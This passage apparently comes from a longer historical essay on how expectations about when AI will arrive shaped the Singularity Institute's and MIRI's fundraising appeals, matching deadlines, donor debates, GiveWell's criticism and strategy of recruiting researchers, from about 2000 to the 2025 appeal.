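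A calculation shows how different the two kinds of urgency are. Let c be the share of the matching money that the Institute will lose if nobody claims it. A $100 gift before the deadline then brings the Institute $100 × (1 + c), and the same gift after the deadline brings $100. If c is 1, missing the deadline by a day halves the value of the gift. If the matching donors would give their money anyway, c is 0 and the deadline makes no difference. The deadline also makes little difference if other people are sure to use up the match.

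In the earlier illustration, where AI has a 10% chance of arriving in any twenty years and a safety theory takes twenty years, delaying the research itself by a month lowers the chance that the theory is ready in time from 90% to about 89.96%. On these assumptions, a donor can believe that the work is very important and still have almost no reason, apart from the match, to give this month rather than next.

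Some donors changed when they gave, though nothing they wrote suggests that they had changed their minds about AI. One had just made an annual donation when the winter drive began, and paid the 2011 donation before 20 January so that it would count. Another pointed out that supporters could save their yearly gift until a match appeared, and give it on 31 December if none did.

A reader of the summer appeal complained of "an artificial sense of urgency", noting that there had been a similar drive not long before and that others would probably follow, but donated anyway. Someone else replied that the appeal used ordinary fundraising methods. The complaint is fair about the deadline, since a donor who expects another match in six months loses little by missing this one, but it doesn't show that the need for the research was artificial.

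A supporter who posted under the name Rain gave the winter drive $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and gave $5,100 in the summer. Rain had other savings and a secure job, but the first gift started an argument about whether people without that security should do the same. One commenter thought it wiser to give a little, build up an emergency fund and give the rest later, because the total would be about the same and the risk much smaller. The argument was about lost jobs and ruined credit ratings rather than when AI might arrive, though the advice depends partly on timing. It is good advice if the Institute can use the money just as well a year later, but it might not be if AI were likely to arrive within a few years.

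The Institute's need for money was less pressing than its fundraising drives made it seem. In February 2011, a few weeks after the winter match ended, Karnofsky asked its representatives whether much more funding would lead to much more activity. They said they had no immediate plans for such funding. They were still preparing for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. They did want a small surplus so that they could hire good people when they met them, which was reasonable but not urgent.

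### How supporters answered

In his 2009 essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky described an annual appeal from the Institute's early years, though he named the organization only in a later edition. He put "some force and poetry" into the appeal and sent it to several mailing lists. Almost immediately, people began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the organization's basic philosophy, and others suggested other sources of money without offering to approach them. Meanwhile donations were arriving, including one of $111.11 with an enthusiastic note, but none of the donors told the lists, so each saw only arguments against what they had just done.

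He compared this with the synagogue of his childhood, where members called out pledges from their seats and anyone with an objection raised it at another time. He did not want to silence critics. He thought a group that tolerates disagreement but is embarrassed by agreement gives its members a false picture of what people think, just as a cult does by suppressing doubt.

By the winter of 2010–11, supporters on LessWrong were behaving more like the synagogue's congregation, listing their gifts in the comments, from a student's $100 to a cheque for $13,200. When the drive's total stood at $8,500, one reader estimated that people had announced about $6,700 of it in the comments. The outsider who examined the tax filings cited Yudkowsky's essay and urged donors to say publicly that they had given and critics to write up their objections.

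Public pledges correct the mistaken belief that nobody else is giving, but they can also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the merits of the work. A commenter who praised Rain's gift identified half a dozen kinds of influence in the announcement and could feel some of them working. If thirty people announce gifts, that is evidence that they find the cause worthwhile, but it is almost no evidence about when AI will arrive.

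In 2012 a commenter on the Institute's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* raised a related worry that if donors give because they feel warmly towards an organization, every further detail gives them one more thing to disagree with. A precise date would be such a detail. This may help explain why appeals kept saying "this century", but that is a guess, and honest uncertainty about the date would explain it just as well.

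### GiveWell's scrutiny

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky declined to call the Institute a strong opportunity for donors. He wrote in the comments on that post that most arguments for giving to reduce existential risk sounded "non-contingent", meaning that they would sound equally good whatever the facts about the present time, the proposed project or the people running it. He preferred projects that expected some visible result in the short or medium term, because real results could then correct their mistakes. Donors can check a promise of an AI by 2010 when that year ends, but they need other milestones to judge a charity that works towards an event at some point this century.

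The Institute's representatives accepted part of this in the 2011 interview. They said they were trying to prove themselves by publishing in academic journals, and that they had few impressive achievements partly because they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had dropped the programming language Flare after deciding that it solved the wrong problem.

During the end-of-year drive, a commenter advised donors to read the interview. Muehlhauser replied that it was out of date and that Jasen Murray, who had given most of the answers, had not represented the Institute well. Helm wrote that calling it an interview with the Institute was a lie. Karnofsky answered that he had asked the Institute's president, Michael Vassar, whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Karnofsky added that Vassar and the chief operating officer had both corrected the notes. Helm thanked him and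 admitted that he had not known this. In January 2012 Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining to him how they could use it.

In May 2012 Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the Institute would probably serve its mission better than donating. Besides his argument about tools, he gave reasons that concerned the organization:

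- It had few impressive endorsements. He doubted that Thiel agreed with its specific views, since Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general.
- It did little to test itself against outside standards, and its staff seemed to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational.
- It spent most of its time on things other than AI or safety theory.
- It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, which was 22% of that year's budget.

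None of these is a claim about when AI will arrive. Thiel's statement in the 2011 appeal supports research on making AI friendly, but it is not the clear endorsement of the Institute's arguments and Friendliness theory that Karnofsky wanted.

Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could make grants later. He thought this would give the Institute an incentive to improve. The plan also depended on timing, because it would work only if a better organization appeared while there was still time for it to do the work. A commenter asked him how likely that was within five or ten years. Someone else, in *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*, had already been giving to fight malaria, partly because they suspected that whatever the Institute did then would matter little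 compared with future work. A better-run Institute would not have removed that donor's doubt about the value of early work.

Muehlhauser had reviewed Karnofsky's draft and agreed with much of the criticism of the Singularity Institute's past competence. He replied under Karnofsky's post that the Institute was making "comprehensive changes". It had published a strategic plan and begun monthly updates, and was interviewing bookkeepers so that an accountant could audit its books. The Institute said its improvements had required more funding than it had in earlier years, and a critic asked whether it was short of resources or of competence. If competence was the problem, a donor could reasonably wait for the changes before giving, but if every donor waited, the Institute could not pay for them. Karnofsky did not argue that every donor should wait, because he thought the case for the Institute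 having some funding was stronger than the case for its having as much as it did.

### The 2025 appeal

In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, again without giving a date for superintelligence. It wrote that the leading companies were rushing to build one, that none existed yet, and that the next few years "may be an especially important window of opportunity". The Institute's early argument was that people had to start soon because a safety theory would take a long time. In the 2025 argument, they had to act soon because governments can't prevent a superintelligence once somebody has built it. This later argument requires an estimate of how long governments have and how long they would take to agree, but not of how long the theory would take.

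The purposes of MIRI's fundraising had changed accordingly. For 2026 it expected to spend about $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research, mostly about policy, and $2.6 million on operations. It wanted to hire people to follow AI news and measure which arguments worked, and to turn its draft of an international agreement into specific steps that politicians could take.

MIRI set its fundraising target at the amount it needed to hold two years of spending in reserve. It expected to begin 2026 with $10 million and spend about $8 million a year, so it was $6 million short. Most of the money raised would therefore pay for work in 2027. Someone who expected superintelligence by the end of 2026 had little reason to donate, except that a larger reserve would let MIRI hire more people immediately.

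This appeal also had a donor's deadline, midnight on 31 December, but MIRI explained that it would receive the $1.6 million matching grant only to the extent that donors matched it by then. For the first $1.6 million, c really was 1. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and secured the whole grant. The donations and the grant came to about $3.4 million of the $6 million, enough to bring the reserve to roughly twenty months.

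## How did beliefs about timing shape the community's mission?

Around 2000, the Institute's supporters expected superhuman AI within about thirty years, and some expected it within ten, so they thought their task was to help build it. Ten years later the Institute gave no date, and it put much of its effort into finding people, training them and starting research that others could continue. Beliefs about timing explain only part of this change.

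### Singularitarians

The word "Singularitarian" originally meant someone who thought technological progress would lead to a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined it as someone who acts to make one more likely. He gave rough ratings for activism: 25% for people who help when an opportunity turns up, 50% for those who look for opportunities, and 80% for those who plan and create them. He admitted that many Singularitarians were just waiting for something to do.

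He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity "as fast as possible". He expected somebody to build either a superweapon or a superintelligence eventually, and thought people could choose only which came first. Leaving the problem to a later generation would not change that choice, and people already alive would die of old age in the meantime. His four grandparents were all living, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also wanted each Singularitarian to treat the goal as a personal one and to carry on alone if all the others died.

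Gordon Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated text from about the same time, stated that members' predictions all fell between then and about 2030. The earliest forecasts of a hard takeoff were for 2005 to 2010. Most members agreed that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, some disaster had probably prevented it.

Worley described two habits that make sense only with dates like these. Singularitarians worked only on technologies that led to the Singularity, because everything else would become pointless or much easier afterwards. A medical researcher whose treatment needs fifteen years might as well stop if superintelligence will arrive in ten and cure every disease, but if it is a century away, stopping would leave several generations without the treatment. Singularitarians also wanted to reach only the few readers who might help write the seed AI, rather than spread their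 ideas to everyone. If the project had only ten years left, a student who needed ten years to learn could contribute little.

Beliefs about the technology also shaped the mission. Yudkowsky's original plan had a deadline of 2010 and called for a whole AI industry. In a note added after the Institute opened, he wrote that the industry might be unnecessary and that a private team would build the seed AI. His main stated reason was a better understanding of seed AI. The task shrank to something a few programmers could attempt because he had become more optimistic about the technology, not because he had changed his mind about how much time was left.

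### Finding and training people

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky thought a safe AI required a theory that nobody had, and he later argued that researchers would need about ten years of training. If AI might be several decades away, someone who starts training now can still contribute, so recruiting is a sensible use of time.

He also had a reason that had little to do with dates. By his own account, he spent a few years failing to get other people involved and concluded that he first had to teach the basics of clear thinking. He thought an appeal for AI research would lose to an appeal for sick kittens unless the audience understood ideas such as expected value. The essays he wrote as a result grew into Less Wrong. Producing researchers through essays takes years, though, so someone aiming at 2010 would hardly have had time for this approach.

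Less Wrong temporarily banned discussion of AI when it opened in 2009. The *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* received an exemption because it was "time-urgent". The urgency was probably about the coming summer, since the post invited people to spend it working on projects in the San Francisco Bay Area, with some chance of staying on.

Fifteen Less Wrong members spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara. In December, in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) invited others to come at any time of year. The Institute would pay for room and board, and for airfare if necessary. Projects included decision theory, a popular book, and academic papers to start a literature on questions such as the speed of takeoff. She also wanted the fellows to think about what to do with their lives in the long term.

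Salamon had three requirements for recruits: an ability to get things done, a serious wish to be rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk. "Dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" was one of fourteen optional extras, along with web design and a legal background. Recruiting so broadly is easier to defend when an organization doesn't know what kind of AI is coming or when, because people can change jobs as they learn more.

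By February 2011 the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, more than a third of the Institute's spending, although the staff told Karnofsky that it had almost paid for itself in donations. They listed "evangelism" among their main activities, by which they meant getting more people interested and preparing for a future team that would build a Friendly AI. The Institute therefore still had the Singularitarians' goal of building the AI, but now as the last step in a longer programme.

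The Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, attracted about 1,000 attendees and made a small profit. According to the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), some speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers, had gone on to do important work relevant to its mission. In their 2010 paper, Yudkowsky and colleagues had proposed expanding the Summits and the fellows programme to draw in outside researchers.

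### A plan for any date

The 2011 plan committed the Institute to solving open problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting more people and money, and running itself better. To find researchers, its staff would visit universities and events such as the Math Olympiad. If annual donations grew by $500,000, the Institute would hire two more full-time researchers and run a two-week summer programme for young people who had done well in mathematics or computing competitions. It would also hand over rationality training to a new organization so that the Institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. A reader of the Less Wrong post *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* asked why the Institute was not handing over the Summit as well.

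The research tasks included estimating the prospects for AGI, so the Institute was planning without a date and treating the date as something to study. Most of its proposals would be reasonable whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2080, so the plan gave little guidance on when to stop recruiting and concentrate on the theory. For example, Yudkowsky was to finish his books on rationality, which might reach future researchers, before returning to Friendly AI. That delay would do much more harm if AI arrived in 2020 than if it arrived in 2060.

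Muehlhauser gave a more direct reason for starting research in a September 2011 interview published by MIRI (2011). He said that it was difficult to predict when future technologies would arrive, but that people could make progress on dozens of open problems in Friendly AI "right now". Unlike research on copying a human brain into a computer, this work did not need vast computing resources. He admitted that nobody yet knew which academic fields would matter, and thought the only way to find out was to make gradual progress in those that seemed relevant. If working on the wrong fields does show which ones are right, this is a good reply to people who wanted to wait until the problem was clearer.

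Muehlhauser was himself one of the Institute's recruits, noticed for his popular posts on Less Wrong. He had studied psychology at university and found that he learned better alone. As executive director, he fairly soon replaced MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), which now carries a notice that the Institute's 2013 priorities have superseded it.

### "The Haste Consideration"

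The clearest argument for recruiting first is in *The haste consideration*, a post from outside the Institute. Matt Wage wrote it in April 2012 for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives advice on careers that do good. The post is about effective altruists, people who devote much of their lives to doing as much good as they can, and does not mention AI.

Wage (2012) compared two worlds. In the first, you do nothing useful for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world. In the second, you spend the two years persuading one other person to do so, then stop. If that person would otherwise have done nothing and is at least as good at it as you are, the second world is at least as good as the first, so two years of recruiting are worth as much as all the years that follow. Wage concluded that the next few years of a person's life may be the most important, and that years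 spent studying are a major drawback of a career.

The argument does not depend on when AI arrives, so it gives even someone who expects AI in 2100 a reason to hurry. It also conflicts with the ten-year rule, because Yudkowsky thought Friendly AI researchers needed the years of study that Wage counted as a drawback.

One objection is that in the first world you might later recruit ten people. Wage replied that the person you recruit in the second world would, by definition, do something at least as good. This reply is valid, but it makes the assumption very demanding, because the recruit has to do as much good as you would over your whole future, including through the people you recruit. Finding such a person in two years is much harder than persuading somebody to join.

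A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how the value of recruiting depends on the time left. Suppose a group starts with one person and doubles every two years while everybody recruits. After t years they all switch to research until AI arrives in year T. The total research they do, in person-years, is

2^(t/2) × (T − t).

This is greatest when they switch about three years before AI arrives.

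| Years until AI | One person does research throughout | Everyone recruits until three years before AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 34 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,086 |

Recruiting adds almost no research if only five years are left, but multiplies it more than fiftyfold if there are twenty. This fits the change in the community's priorities between 2000 and 2010.

The model also shows how recruiting could go wrong. A thousand person-years of work done in three calendar years are not much use for a theory whose steps must be done in order. If everybody needs ten years of training before starting research, the twenty-year total falls from 1,086 person-years to about 34. A group with an uncertain timeline also can't know when three years are left. If it plans for year 20 and AI arrives in year 12, its members will have done no research.

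Groups also stop doubling eventually. In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Brian Tomasik imagined a quantity that grows from 1 to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46, and then stays at 50. Starting a year ahead raises the total over the 23 periods he considered by only 5.5%, although it seems to double the quantity at first. He also found it implausible that activists in a movement growing by 50% a year in 1975 should have considered a year of their work equal to almost 200,000 years of work in 2005.

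Tomasik argued that AGI could restore the case for haste. If the first AGI locks in certain values, what matters is how much support a movement has when AGI arrives. In his example, starting a year earlier gives the movement 24 supporters instead of 14 if AGI arrives in the fifth period, but makes no difference if it arrives in the twelfth, when there are 50 either way. Recruiting a year earlier therefore matters most if AGI arrives while the movement is still growing quickly.

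Growth did slow down. *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's post, puts the growth of effective altruism at over 50% a year around 2010 and about 10% in 2018–2020, and reports similar patterns in AI safety. At 50% a year a group doubles in less than two years, as Wage assumed, but at 10% it takes more than seven. The author had also found that close friends were the easiest people to persuade and that later recruits were harder. The author thought some students should spend only about a month of full-time work on recruiting, and others a year.

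The retrospective also warns that recruits may not change their minds when their recruiters do. This would have been a serious problem for anyone who joined in 2000 to build AI as fast as possible. A commenter replied that recruiting can still be worthwhile. Suppose a year of it produces two years of other people's work, and you later discover a cause ten times as important. If only a quarter of that work moves to the new cause, you have gained half a year there, worth as much as five years on the old one. The author accepted part of this, but still thought recruiting was a bad way to deal with uncertainty, partly because recruiters have less time to think and become more attached to their message.

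### Commitment and its costs

The sense of mission attracted unusually committed people. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky wrote that he lived free of ordinary guilt about the world's suffering because he was working to end all of it. In 2009, Salamon made a similar appeal to talented people who had not applied because they doubted their ability. She wrote that such timidity "destroys the world", because it leaves the world unsaved. Her appeal might bring in good applicants who lacked confidence, but it could also make an ordinary decision about a summer job feel like a moral failure.

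In the discussion of his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser quoted a letter from a first-year mathematics student who wanted to work on Friendly AI. The student had been a utilitarian since age eleven and, at about twelve, had written that preventing the heat death of the universe was humanity's greatest moral duty. If the ten-year rule applied, the student would be ready for this work in about 2021.

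Karnofsky, though a sceptic, wrote on GiveWell's blog in 2010 that the community interested him partly because so many of its members thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. When he interviewed the Institute's representatives in 2011, he told them he had little sense of whether they had the right team. He doubted the relevance of their publications, which were in philosophy, and suggested that they prove their ability by developing something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software.

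The representatives disagreed because they wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one, and publishing ideas generally useful for AGI might help the wrong people. Withholding such ideas may have been prudent, but it also kept the Institute away from the researchers whose respect it needed. A commenter on the Q&A pointed out that the Institute had to show good work to attract funding and researchers, but if it considered its best work too dangerous to release, outsiders would reasonably suspect that it had none. Muehlhauser replied that plenty of research could be done openly. He agreed that the Institute needed to publish more, and said he was writing papers summarising the basics so that others could build on them.

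Too much recruiting can also make recruiting harder. In a comment that Tomasik quotes, Ord said that a group that only recruits people to recruit more people won't grow much, and that it would be far more convincing if it spent perhaps half its time on the work itself. The commenter on the Q&A had a similar complaint. The Institute said it was solving some of the most important problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy, and the commenter asked where the progress was.

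The recruiting methods may have contributed to this. Essays on rationality attract people interested in rationality, only some of whom can do original mathematics. The Institute's interest in competition winners in its 2011 plan suggests that it had noticed this gap. Another commenter complained that the Institute kept finding reasons not to publish statistics on whether its rationality camps had worked. With no date for AI and little published research, outsiders had few other ways to judge whether the years of recruiting were working.
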